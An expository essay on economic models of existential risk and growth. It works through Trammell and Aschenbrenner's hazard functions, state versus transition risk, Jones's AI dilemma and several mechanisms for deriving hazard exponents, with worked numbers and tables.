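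Aschenbrenner's older model supports this reading, despite its different hazard function. When η is at least as large as ε and γ is high enough, the hazard rate falls at γ − 1 times the growth rate of consumption per person, as in the newer model. When ε is moderately larger than η, a planner can also do better than the constant-share rule by moving resources towards safety as people grow richer. Aschenbrenner finds that this stops working if ε is much larger than η and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

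*The Economics of p(doom)* models a planner who chooses whether to accept transformative AI, which speeds up growth but may cause extinction. When the hazard rate has a fixed ceiling, a planner with γ above 1 accepts the technology only if that ceiling is very low, no matter how fast the economy grows.

The power function produces the constant rates of change, including the steady 0.4% fall on which the 65% depends, and the sudden switch from no sacrifice to a growing one. When β is above α, it also ensures that consumption keeps growing exponentially while the hazard rate falls, which a γ above 1 cannot do alone. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of δ = Ax, where both elasticities are 1, the planner ends up holding consumption down, the hazard rate doesn't fall to zero, and the chance of surviving forever is zero for any γ above 1. Whether other hazard functions let consumption grow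 fast enough is a separate question from whether people value safety more as they get richer.

### Faster growth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main claim about growth, that speeding it up lowers cumulative state risk, needs neither a power function nor a planner. State risk is the danger that comes from being at a given technology level. Each level adds to cumulative risk its hazard rate multiplied by the time society spends there. In symbols,

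X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA,

where dA/dt is the speed of technological change at each level. If society passes through some range of technology twice as fast, that range contributes half as much risk. The hazard rate could rise, fall and rise again along the way without affecting the argument.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a sudden leap today equal to ten years of growth. Technology rises by 22% at once and the hazard rate jumps from 0.1% to 0.12%. Yet cumulative risk falls by 0.011, because humanity skips ten years of exposure. This raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, a small gain for so large a leap. People living through such an acceleration may well think it has made things worse, since dangerous technologies arrive sooner.

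The leap has to be permanent, because society would not skip anything if technology rose by 10% for a few years and then returned to its old path. Before the turning point, such a boom raises the hazard rate by 10% while it lasts. After the turning point, the planner responds by giving up more, and the hazard rate falls by about 2%.

If cumulative risk is infinite to begin with, a temporary acceleration makes no difference to survival, but a permanent one can. When technology grows as t^k, the planner's hazard rate falls fast enough only if

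k > (β+γ−1) / ((β−α)(γ−1)).

(The December 2024 version mistakenly prints α − β in the denominator.) The threshold exponent is 5 in the simulation, so a society whose technology grew as the fourth power of time would eventually destroy itself, while one whose technology grew as the sixth power might not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider the opposite case, a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate was probably lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the century again, and with enough repetitions it would presumably not survive.

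Adding a planner to the model strengthens the argument because x depends on expected growth as well as on the technology level. Faster future growth makes the future more valuable, so a planner who is already giving up consumption gives up more of it now. If x depended only on the technology level, so would the hazard rate, and the reasoning without policy would apply unchanged, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in slides for a January 2025 conference.

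People who care about how long humanity lasts are an exception. With γ = 0.5 and the simulation's other parameters, growth leads to a permanent hazard rate of 0.5% a year and an expected survival time of 200 years. Holding the rate at today's 0.1% would give 1,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life when γ is below 1. In the online discussion of Aschenbrenner's post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which introduced the 2019 draft, a reader raised the general point and asked whether the expected number of lives matters more than the chance of surviving forever. Aschenbrenner replied that worlds where humanity survives for a very long time are dramatically more valuable than worlds where catastrophe is inevitable, but that he wanted to think more about inevitable catastrophes that are a long way off.

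Another participant in that discussion doubted that stagnation would be so dangerous. If growth stopped for a thousand years, nobody would be inventing new dangers, so the hazard rate should drop close to zero. A defender of the model conceded that it leaves out experiments that might go wrong, but attributed most of the present danger to things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. If the current hazard rate were 1% a century, stopping growth might lower it to 0.8%. Those figures are guesses, and the argument for speed depends heavily on them. If most of the danger came from new inventions, the time spent at each technology level would matter much less.

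The claim is also more qualified in the December 2025 version, where Trammell and Aschenbrenner rule out a tradeoff between consumption and cumulative risk only while growth is below the rate that minimises risk. Above that rate, society presumably faces one.

### Rivalry instead of a planner

Carl Shulman, who has written widely on catastrophic risk, objects that no planner sets the world's policy on existential risk, and that a model with one leaves out nearly all of the problem. A planner would spend nothing on nuclear war and have no nuclear arsenals, and would have invested enough after SARS to stop COVID-19 early. In reality, even the largest country is a small part of the world, and politicians think about their own terms of office. Countries also build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Shulman thinks the world could easily have both low risk and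 high consumption if it solved these problems, and that the level of consumption would not be the key factor if it didn't.

Trammell replied that the world underinvests in safety mainly because people neglect future generations, and only secondarily because countries neglect each other. He guessed that the United States would pay perhaps ten times as much for a given reduction in risk if it cared equally about everyone alive, and many orders of magnitude more if it stopped discounting the future. He also thought, without much confidence, that arms races were less likely to cause a catastrophe than ordinary carelessness in pursuit of profit. Shulman answered that patience can make rivalry worse, because patient countries place more value on controlling the long-run future. During the American nuclear monopoly, some scientists argued for a preventive war because they feared lasting totalitarianism.

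The model can represent a selfish decision-maker who counts only part of the value of the future, which has an effect similar to impatience. If the decision-maker in the simulation counts only a tenth of that value, as a country with a tenth of the world's people might, the planner's condition becomes C^(1−γ) = βδv/10. The turning point is then delayed by about 80 years, the hazard rate peaks at nearly 0.9%, and the chance of survival falls from 65% to about 11%. Survival remains possible because the hazard rate still falls by 0.4% a year in the long run.

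In Shulman's arms races, by contrast, a country takes risks to gain on its rivals. If rivalry added even 0.01% a year to the hazard rate, and growing wealth did not reduce that part, cumulative risk would be infinite whatever the values of α, β and γ. Whether wealth does reduce it is an open question. In a draft model, Currie (2026, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*) finds that if racing raises consumption, the same wealth effect eventually makes the racers rich enough to stop. But the outcome is often worse than a planner would choose. In a second model, Currie finds that it improves when the teams trust each other or when the leader is far ahead.

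Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge in their conclusion that their policy results assume optimal policy, and that without it the effect of acceleration may weaken or reverse. They cite Shulman and Thornley for the view that actual policy is far from optimal. They argue that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the safety that wealth would otherwise bring.

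The paper's example of fatal acceleration, in which a protective factor improves over time regardless of technology, shows how such a failure could happen. It could happen even if policy isn't lax at the start. On the simulation's long-run path, the consumption share shrinks by 1.2% a year. Suppose a treaty that nobody can amend fixes this rate. With growth of 2%, the hazard rate falls by 0.4% a year and humanity may survive. If growth rises to 3%, the hazard rate rises by 0.6% a year and catastrophe is certain. A planner free to respond would instead make the share shrink by 1.8% a year, and the hazard rate would fall by 0.6% a year.

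## When the danger comes from the speed of change

The case for faster growth rests on state risk, but other dangers come from the move to a new technology level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call these dangers transition risk, and their January 2025 slides give two examples, a frontier virology laboratory and an AI system whose effects are unknown but immediate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain one that destroys civilisation. In the purest version of this picture, a society that stops inventing is safe, whatever technologies it already has.

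Making risk depend on the rate of change of technology was an early idea for extending Aschenbrenner's model, and it appears in *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do this in their December 2024 version by adding one factor to their hazard function:

δ = δ̄ A^α (dA/dt)^ζ x^β.

Here dA/dt is the speed of technological change and ζ is the elasticity of the hazard rate with respect to that speed. If ζ is zero, the hazard rate does not depend on speed, and the function reduces to the earlier one. If ζ is above zero, the hazard rate is zero whenever technology is not changing.

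### What ζ measures

Suppose each unit of A is one new technology, and introducing it is an experiment that might go wrong. Then dA/dt is the number of experiments per year, and ζ determines whether it is safer to run them together or one at a time.

Society could run two equally dangerous experiments in separate years, one this year and one next year, or run both this year. If ζ is 1, running both this year doubles this year's hazard rate, so the total danger is the same either way. If ζ is 2, this year's hazard rate quadruples, and the total danger is twice as high as with separate years. If ζ is 0.5, this year's hazard rate rises by only 41%, and the total danger is 29% lower than with separate years.

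An exponent of 1 fits independent experiments. It would be higher if two laboratories relied on the same emergency team, which could handle one accident but not two. It would be lower if they could share one shipment of a dangerous virus instead of each needing its own.

The exponent α now describes how the danger of an experiment changes as technology advances, and its meaning depends on what counts as one experiment. If an experiment is a 1% increase in A instead of one more unit, it helps to write the function as

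δ = δ̄ A^(α+ζ) g^ζ x^β,

where g is the growth rate of technology. Later experiments are then more dangerous than earlier ones if α + ζ is above zero. Anyone who believes that the hazard rate has risen while growth and policy stayed roughly constant has to accept that α + ζ is positive.

This form also shows why we cannot distinguish state risk from transition risk using a history of steady growth. With g constant at 2% and x constant, the hazard rate grows by 2% a year if α = 1 and ζ = 0, if α = 0 and ζ = 1, or if α = −1 and ζ = 2. The three models fit the same past equally well but make very different predictions about what would happen if growth sped up.

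### Faster growth without policy

To see the effect of speed, leave out policy by setting x to 1. Cumulative risk is then

X = ∫ δ̄ A^α (dA/dt)^ζ dt.

As under state risk, this total can run over technology levels instead of years. Substituting dA/(dA/dt) for dt gives

X = ∫ δ̄ A^α (dA/dt)^(ζ−1) dA.

Faster progress raises the danger per year but reduces the number of years of exposure. If ζ is below 1, the shorter exposure outweighs the higher annual danger, so acceleration lowers cumulative risk. The two effects cancel at ζ = 1, and acceleration raises cumulative risk if ζ is above 1.

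Suppose that at today's speed society would take 50 years to cross some range of technology, with a steady hazard rate of 0.1% a year. Crossing the range then adds 0.05 to cumulative risk.

| ζ | Hazard rate at double speed | Risk from the range at half speed | At today's speed | At double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 0.071 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
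| 2 | 0.4% | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

At ζ = 2, doubling the speed raises the chance of a catastrophe on the way from 4.9% to 9.5%.

This result does not depend on the hazard rate being a power function of A. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner replace δ̄A^αx^β with an arbitrary function of A and x, so some discoveries can be far more dangerous than others, and the dangerous ones can come in any order. The assumption that ζ is constant also matters less than it seems, because the effect of a small acceleration depends only on whether the elasticity of the hazard rate with respect to speed is above or below 1 at the present speed.

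With ζ = 0.5, crossing the range at a hundredth of today's speed would take 5,000 years and raise the range's contribution to cumulative risk from 0.05 to 0.5. But stopping before the range would cut that contribution to zero, because society would never do the experiments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that complete stagnation is always the safest path in this model if ζ is above zero. Their claims about acceleration concern a society that will do the experiments sooner or later.

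### Jones's two models

If α is −1, ζ is 1 and x stays at 1, the function becomes

δ = δ̄ (dA/dt)/A = δ̄g.

The hazard rate is proportional to the growth rate, so each doubling of technology carries the same risk however long it takes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this is essentially the "Russian roulette" model in Jones's 2016 article and also his later model of AI.

The roulette idea already appeared in Jones's 2010 draft. Nearly all new ideas make people richer, but each carries a tiny chance of disaster, and Jones asks whether society should at some point decide it is rich enough and stop developing them. His answer depends on γ, the curvature of utility. If γ is below 1, growth continues until the disaster happens, which it eventually must. If γ is 1 or more, growth slows to zero at a finite level of consumption, and society is then safe if no disaster has happened yet.

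*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) applies the same reasoning to an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity in each year of use. Both numbers are illustrative, and Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up". After T years of use, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(0.1T) and the chance of survival is e^(−0.01T). A society that multiplies its consumption by m therefore survives with probability m^(−0.1), so δ̄ is 0.1, the yearly risk divided by the growth rate.

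Society should use the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10 here. Jones puts the current value in the United States at about 6.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption when society stops, relative to today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

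If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the ratio is 5. A year of life is worth more than that for all of these values of γ, so society should not use the AI at all. With γ at 2 or more, even infinite consumption does little to change Jones's caution, because utility has an upper limit. He finds an important exception if AI also cures diseases, since longer lives do not lose their value the way extra consumption does.

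Speed by itself makes no difference in this model. If AI produced growth of 20% a year at a risk of 2% a year, instead of 10% at 1%, society would stop at the same level of consumption and with the same total risk, but in half the time.

### Why growth stops only at exactly ζ = 1

The stopping level comes from comparing the benefit of one more small step in technology with the expected loss from it. The step raises consumption slightly for as long as humanity lasts, which is worth u′(A)/ρ per unit of A if society stops afterwards. The expected loss per unit of A is the danger, δ̄A^α(dA/dt)^(ζ−1), multiplied by the value of the future, u(A)/ρ.

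At ζ = 1 the speed disappears from the cost. As society grows richer, the benefit falls relative to the cost, and at some finite level the next step is no longer worth taking at any speed. With α = −1 and γ above 1, that level is

A = ((δ̄ + γ − 1)/δ̄)^(1/(γ−1)),

in units where a consumption level of 1 makes life only just worth living. For δ̄ = 0.1 and γ = 2 this is 11. Jones's figure for the value of life implies that Americans are now at 7 on this scale, and 11/7 is the 1.57 in the table. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a finite stopping level also exists for any α above −γ.

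If ζ is above 1, slow steps are safer than fast ones, and a slow enough step carries almost no danger. It is therefore always worth taking. Suppose that the AI's yearly risk varies with the square of the growth rate, so that growth of 10% still carries a risk of 1% but growth of 5% carries only 0.25%. At Jones's stopping point with γ = 2, growth of 10% is no longer worth the risk, yet growth of 5% is, because each step now carries half the danger. Society would keep growing, ever more slowly as it became richer. The condition for the best speed, if society plans to stop afterwards, is

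ζ δ̄ A^α (dA/dt)^(ζ−1) = u′(A)/u(A).

(When Trammell and Aschenbrenner solve this for the speed, they omit the first ζ.)

If ζ is below 1, a given advance in technology is less dangerous when it happens faster. A sufficiently sudden jump carries almost no danger, so stopping is never optimal. No other plan is optimal either, because a faster and larger jump would always be better. With research costs added to the model, an optimal plan exists only if those costs rise steeply enough with speed. Otherwise the planner would want to alternate rapidly between fast and slow growth.

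Jones's result is therefore what economists call knife-edge, because it holds only when ζ is exactly 1. In practice, though, the difference matters only when ζ is well away from 1. At ζ = 0.99, halving the danger of a step would require progress about 10³⁰ times as fast, which no society could achieve. At ζ = 1.01, with γ = 2 and the risk of 10% growth still at 1% a year, the best growth rate falls below 0.001% a year by the time consumption is 10% above Jones's stopping point, so growth has practically stopped.

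### When a planner can respond

Policy re-enters the model once the planner can choose x. If technology grows at a constant rate, α + ζ replaces α, so β must now exceed α + ζ. The earlier simulation, which gave a 65% chance of survival, would be identical if all its risk were transitional, with α = 0, ζ = 1 and δ̄ rescaled to match.

A change in speed now has a further effect, because the planner gives up more consumption when the danger per year rises. For a given technology level and a given value of the future, the best x after the turning point varies as

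(dA/dt)^(−ζ/(β+γ−1)).

The hazard rate varies as the speed to the power ζ, multiplied by x^β. Putting these together, its overall elasticity in speed is

ζ(γ−1)/(β+γ−1),

which is smaller than ζ. As before, acceleration lowers cumulative risk if this elasticity is below 1, which means

ζ < 1 + β/(γ−1).

With the simulation's values of β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold is 5 instead of 1. The next table keeps β at 2 and shows what happens if society briefly doubles its speed when ζ is 2. Without a policy response, the risk from the technologies society passes through would double.

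| γ | Threshold for ζ | Change in risk when speed doubles, with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 | −34% |
| 2 | 3 | −21% |
| 3 | 2 | None |
| 4 | 1.67 | +15% |

A high γ makes acceleration more dangerous, even though it also makes people value safety more as they grow richer. With a high γ, the pain of cutting consumption rises quickly as the cuts get larger, so the planner makes only a small extra sacrifice when the danger rises.

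Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard a γ of 2 or less as standard in macroeconomics. If α is also at least −1, acceleration lowers risk once the planner has begun to give up consumption, because the requirement that β exceeds α + ζ keeps ζ below the threshold. Before then, a small acceleration leaves x at 1, and the threshold is still 1. In their simulation the turning point is about 25 years away, so if ζ were 2, speeding up slightly today would increase risk.

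The size of the response is also hard to believe. In the table's first row, the planner reacts to a doubling of speed by cutting consumption by 43% for as long as the acceleration lasts. A government that took several years to agree on even a tenth of that cut would leave the world much closer to the case without policy.

The calculation also holds the value of the future constant, which is reasonable only for a brief acceleration. When growth itself is dangerous, a longer acceleration could make the future less valuable and so weaken the planner's reason to protect it. Under state risk, a longer acceleration never makes the future less valuable.

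### One safeguard for many experiments

Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their function exaggerates one advantage of speed. Suppose that β is close to 1 and ζ is 1, and that society wants to halve the danger of two experiments. If it runs them one after the other, it has to halve its consumption for two periods. If it runs them together, under the function it has to do so for only one, because the same sacrifice protects against both.

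Some safeguards, such as wastewater monitoring, can cover many experiments at once. But if two simultaneous experiments need twice the safety equipment, running them together doesn't reduce the safety effort required. The threshold for ζ would then be closer to 1 than the formula gives, by an amount that depends on how much of the world's safety effort can be shared across experiments.

Taken to its limit, the assumption implies that once Jones's model with ζ = 1 includes this kind of policy, stopping is no longer best at any technology level. The planner prefers a burst of extremely fast progress during which people consume almost nothing, because one short period of hardship can protect against any number of experiments. This strange result is a reason to distrust the function at high speeds, but it does little to weaken Jones's case for stopping. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the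 model as "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk.

### The risk-minimising growth rate

A world with nuclear arsenals and virology laboratories presumably has both state risk and transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object in their December 2025 version that the existing literature studies settings in which stagnation is perfectly safe. In a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, they explain that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rate is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, so that each additional simultaneous experiment adds more danger than the last. The growth rate that minimises total risk may then be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive".

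A single power of speed cannot describe this mixture, because it makes stagnation perfectly safe when ζ is above zero and leaves out transition risk when ζ is zero. Its elasticity is also the same at every speed. Without policy, crossing a given range of technology is therefore safest at the highest possible speed, safest at the lowest, or equally safe at every speed. For an intermediate speed to be safest, the elasticity must rise from below 1 to above 1 as speed increases.

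The simplest function with this property adds a constant to a power. Let s be the state risk per year, c the transition risk per year at today's speed, and m the speed as a multiple of today's. The hazard rate is s + cm^ζ, and the risk per step of technology is proportional to

s/m + c m^(ζ−1).

The first term grows without limit as m approaches zero, because society then spends an enormous time at each level. This is why any state risk, however small, rules out stagnation as the safest choice. If ζ is 1 or less, the whole expression falls as m rises, and faster is always safer. If ζ is above 1, the safest speed is

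m = (s/(c(ζ−1)))^(1/ζ).

| State risk as a share of today's hazard rate | Safest speed if ζ = 1.1 | If ζ = 1.5 | If ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 8.1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 80% | 29 | 4 | 2 |

If growth today is 2% a year, a speed of 8.1 means growth of about 16%, so the safest rate can be high, but it can also be a small fraction of today's. A positive safest rate implies only that a government should not stop growth for ever, which few people propose. Whether growth is now too fast depends on ζ and on the share of state risk, and nobody has measured either. The earlier guess that stopping growth would remove a fifth of today's hazard corresponds to the last row, where society should speed up at all three values of ζ.

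Moderate mistakes in the speed of growth add fairly little risk. With ζ = 2 and equal shares of the two risks, growing 20% faster than the safest speed raises the risk per step by less than 2%, and growing at twice or half that speed raises it by 25%.

A planner might also choose a speed other than the safest one. Suppose Jones's society faces a state risk of 0.1% a year at every technology level. The state risk reduces the benefit and the harm of another step by the same proportion, because both depend on how long humanity can expect to enjoy the future. The planner would therefore stop at the same level of consumption as before, and humanity could then expect to survive for about another 1,000 years.

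## Deriving the form from a mechanism

All the exponents so far have been assumptions. One way to justify them is to describe how a catastrophe would happen and work out the hazard rate from the description. Several simple mechanisms give a power function and determine its exponent.

### Independent actors

Suppose that E people, laboratories or governments could each end civilisation, and that each has the same small probability P of doing so in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If they act independently, the chance that civilisation lasts y years is

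(1 − P)^(Ey).

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos 2017) estimates how long a society with advanced biotechnology can expect to last, using a model in which each of E actors independently has a probability P of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The hazard rate is −E log(1 − P), which is approximately EP when P is small. It is proportional to the number of actors, so the exponent on E is 1. The probability of a catastrophe within a year does not have a constant elasticity, because it levels off at 1 as E grows.

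Sotos puts E at about 2 for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia, and fears that biotechnology will raise it enormously. Between 2008 and 2015, scientific articles on genetic techniques listed more than 1.5 million different authors, nearly 180,000 of them on five or more articles. Sotos thinks that a few innovations could bring E to 10,000. If P were then one in ten million, the hazard rate would be 0.1% a year, the figure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner adopt for the present. (Sotos's catastrophe is milder than theirs, since civilisation only has to lose the ability to communicate with other stars.) With a million actors, P would have to be one in a billion to give the same hazard rate.

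Actors can differ in how dangerous they are without changing the exponent, because the hazard rates of E independent actors add up to E times their average. The exponent changes if later arrivals are more or less dangerous than earlier ones. Governments might get a dangerous technology first, then well-run laboratories, then almost anyone. If the hazard from the i-th actor is proportional to i^s, the total is roughly proportional to E^(1+s). With s = 0.5, ten times as many actors create about 32 times the hazard. One person who acquires the technology in order to use it could add more to the hazard than all the others combined, and the number of actors would then be a poor predictor of the hazard rate.

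The growth models include technology, A, but not the number of actors, E, so a modeller must also specify how E depends on A. If E is proportional to A, then α is 1. Other relationships are just as easy to imagine. Suppose a weapon has a fixed price, everyone's wealth grows in proportion to A, and wealth follows a Pareto distribution. The number of people with wealth above w is then proportional to w^(−θ), and the number who can afford the weapon grows as A^θ, so α equals θ. But once everybody can afford it, further growth adds no new actors and α drops to zero.

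### Dangerous pairs

If the danger comes from rivalry, the number of pairs may matter more than the number of actors. With n states there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair is equally likely to start a final war, independently of the others, the elasticity of the hazard rate in n is

(2n − 1)/(n − 1).

If the hazard rate is proportional to the number of pairs of nuclear-armed states, its elasticity with respect to the number of states is 3 for two states, 2.1 for nine and 2.01 for a hundred. The hazard function therefore approaches a power function with an exponent of 2 only when the number of states is large. The nine states that now have nuclear weapons form 36 pairs. A tenth state would bring the number of pairs to 45, so the hazard rate would rise by 25% for an 11% increase in the number of states.

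Real pairs of states do not behave like this. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, cites considerable evidence that pairs do not generate wars independently, and that the likelihood of war between two states varies with time, place and the kind of state. He also finds that the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 are consistent with a constant rate of one new war every 1.91 years, although the number of states changed enormously. If all pairs were alike and independent, quadrupling the number of states would have multiplied the number of wars by about 16. The exponent may be lower because most states have no quarrel with distant ones. If each new state makes enemies only of a few neighbours, the number of dangerous pairs grows in proportion to n, and the exponent is 1 again.

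### Layers of protection

The simplest mechanism for β, the exponent on the consumption share, is a series of safeguards. Suppose that dangerous accidents begin at some rate r, and that each one becomes a catastrophe only if k independent safeguards all fail. If each safeguard fails with a probability proportional to x, say cx, the hazard rate is

r(cx)^k,

so β is k. A guard who is on duty for a fraction 1 − x of the time misses a fraction x of intruders, and two guards who keep independent hours miss x² of them. If society gives up more consumption to lengthen both guards' hours, the hazard rate falls with the square of x.

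On this reading, the β = 2 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation means two layers, and their requirement that β exceed 1 means at least two. Their rough estimate of β from spending figures is above 86, which would mean at least 87 layers, and it is hard to think of that many independent ways to stop the same pandemic.

A layer in this sense has to be able to prevent the catastrophe on its own. Many defences consist instead of steps that must all succeed. Sotos describes the response to an engineered pathogen: someone has to detect the attack, identify the agent, and then develop, test, manufacture, distribute and administer a remedy before the disease takes hold. If each of k steps fails with probability cx, the defence as a whole fails with probability

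1 − (1 − cx)^k,

which is close to kcx when x is small. The exponent is then 1, however many steps there are. A country could therefore have a long list of safety programmes and still have a β of 1.

The derivation also requires the safeguards to fail independently. A fault that disables every layer at once, such as a corrupt inspectorate, adds a lower-exponent term to the hazard rate, and that term dominates when x is small.

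### Shocks of different sizes

Safety spending might also help society to withstand shocks instead of preventing them. Suppose that shocks arrive at a rate λ, and that society survives any shock up to a size R and none above it. The hazard rate is λ multiplied by the chance that a shock is larger than R. If shocks follow a power law, so that this chance is (R/s)^(−τ) for all sizes above some minimum s, then

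δ = λ(R/s)^(−τ).

If R is proportional to safety spending H, the exponent η in Aschenbrenner's function equals τ, the tail exponent of the shocks. This links power-law distributions to constant-elasticity hazard functions, which are otherwise different things.

Deaths in war are the obvious case to try. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Clauset estimated that, among the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the number of wars at each size falls as a power law with an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07. That exponent describes the density. The exponent for the chance of exceeding a given size is lower by 1, so τ is 0.53. A modeller who used 1.53 for η would greatly exaggerate the value of safety spending.

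Wars above the threshold began at a rate of about 0.28 a year, so the hazard rate would be

δ = 0.28 × (R/7,061)^(−0.53).

The hazard rate would be 2% a year for a society that could survive a war with up to a million battle deaths, and 0.6% for one that could survive up to ten million. Doubling R cuts the hazard rate by 31%, and halving the hazard rate takes a 3.7-fold increase in R. The formula predicts a war as deadly as the Second World War about once every 220 years. Clauset, who averages over many fits to resampled data, estimates once every 161 years.

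The exponent depends on what counts as one shock. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) puts the density exponent at roughly 1.5 to 1.7 across several studies of whole wars, but at around 2.5 for clashes and attacks within a war. These would give an η of 0.5 to 0.7 if each shock society has to survive is a whole war, and about 1.5 if each is a single clash or attack.

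World population puts a limit on the power law. With R at 8 billion, the formula gives a hazard rate of 0.017% a year, which means that about once in 6,000 years there would be a war with more battle deaths than there are people. If wars follow the power law up to the size of the population, N, and larger ones never happen, the elasticity of the hazard rate in R is no longer −τ. It is

−τ / (1 − (R/N)^τ).

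| Largest war society can survive, as a share of world population | Elasticity of the hazard rate in R |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.54 |
| 10% | −0.75 |
| 50% | −1.7 |
| 90% | −9.8 |

The elasticity is nearly constant for wars of the sizes in Clauset's data. It changes most for wars that kill at least half of humanity, which are the ones that matter for extinction. Alternatively, the cap could mean that any war whose uncapped death toll would exceed the world population kills everyone, however resilient humanity is. The hazard rate would then stop falling at some positive level, and the chance of surviving forever would be zero. We can't tell from the data which version is right, because battlefield deaths in the largest recorded war were only 0.7% of the world population at the time.

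The mechanism can also produce the exponent on consumption. Richer societies build bigger weapons, so suppose that the size of every shock is proportional to total consumption C. The hazard rate then depends on R/C, and

δ ∝ C^τ H^(−τ).

Here ε and η are equal. If the number of shocks also grows in proportion to C, ε is 1 + τ. In both cases society survives only if safety spending grows faster than consumption. The mechanism is therefore at least a weak reason to expect that ε − η isn't negative.

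Everything changes if large shocks are much rarer than a power law implies. Suppose that the chance of a shock larger than R is e^(−R/M), where M is the average size. The hazard rate is then

δ = λ e^(−R/M),

and its elasticity in R is −R/M, which grows in size with R. If M is one million deaths, raising R from one million to ten million cuts the hazard rate by a factor of about 8,000. Under the power law with τ = 0.53, the same improvement cuts it by a factor of 3.4.

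In Gan's model of an AI company, the hazard rate falls exponentially as the company's stock of safety knowledge grows. In Gan's main scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research has to halve the hazard rate 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all the company's computing power goes to safety, and the sixth takes as long as the first. With a constant elasticity of −1, each halving would require the stock of knowledge to double, so the sixth would need 32 times as much new knowledge as the first. The exponential follows from how Gan measures knowledge, so the substantive assumption is that a month of research at a given level of AI capability produces the same number of halvings however many the company has already made.

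### The weakest link

Engineers use another power law for materials that break at their weakest point, which they owe to Waloddi Weibull. Applied to a society, it might go as follows. Civilisation depends on n parts, such as food supply and the command of nuclear forces, and it collapses if any of them breaks. Technology puts each part under a stress s. Nobody knows how strong the parts are, but the chance that a given part is too weak to bear s is (s/s₀)^w when s is small. All the parts hold with probability

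(1 − (s/s₀)^w)^n ≈ e^(−n(s/s₀)^w).

The risk of collapse is therefore a power function of stress with exponent w, and is proportional to the number of parts. A high w means the parts are nearly equal in strength, so there is little danger until the stress approaches s₀. With w = 20, halving the stress makes collapse about a million times less likely.

Weibull derives the power function from an assumption about weak parts. That assumption has some independent support, because when there are many parts only the very weakest matter, and many distributions of strength are approximately power functions near zero. But perhaps every part can bear some minimum stress, because engineers test it before use. The hazard rate is then zero below that minimum. Just above it, the elasticity is extremely high, and it falls towards w as the stress increases.

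Weibull's formula gives the chance of collapse under a single load, and there are two ways to turn it into a hazard rate. One is to assume that parts wear out and society replaces them, so each year is a new test with new weak points. The yearly hazard rate is then n(s/s₀)^w. If the stress s is proportional to A, this is state risk with α = w.

If instead the parts keep their strength, a society that has survived a given stress once will survive it again. Only new stress is dangerous, and the hazard rate is

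δ = n w s^(w−1) (ds/dt) / s₀^w.

With stress proportional to A, this is a transition risk with α = w − 1 and ζ = 1. Under this reading, without policy, the total risk of reaching a given technology level doesn't depend on how fast society reaches it. Whether the same weak points can justify faster growth therefore depends on whether they stay where they are.

### Redundant safeguards

In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive a different hazard function from a mechanism. Each unit of consumption carries a hazard rate δ̄ if nothing protects it. Each unit of safety goods assigned to it is a further independent safeguard, which multiplies that rate by e^(−b). If a safeguard halves the danger, b is 0.69. Society divides its H units of safety goods equally among C units of consumption, so each has H/C safeguards. Since the units of consumption are also independent, their hazard rates add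 up to

δ = δ̄ C e^(−bH/C).

Substituting C = Ax and H = A(1 − x) gives

δ = δ̄ A x e^(−b(1−x)/x).

The elasticity in A at a constant x is 1 at every level, as with Sotos's independent actors. The elasticity in x is

1 + b/x,

which rises without limit as x approaches zero. So the mechanism does not support a constant β. With b = 1 the elasticity is 2 at x = 1, the same as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, which makes the two functions easy to compare.

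| Consumption share x | Elasticity in x with redundancy | Share of hazard left with β = 2 | Share of hazard left with redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 81% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 25% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 1% | 0.001% |

A society that gives up a tenth of its possible consumption could not tell which hazard function it faces, but a society that gives up nine tenths is about 800 times safer with redundancy than without it.

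As in the original model, the hazard rate first rises and later falls. For γ above 1, Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that in the long run

- the consumption share falls in proportion to 1/t, approaching b/(gγt), and
- the hazard rate falls at the rate g(γ − 1).

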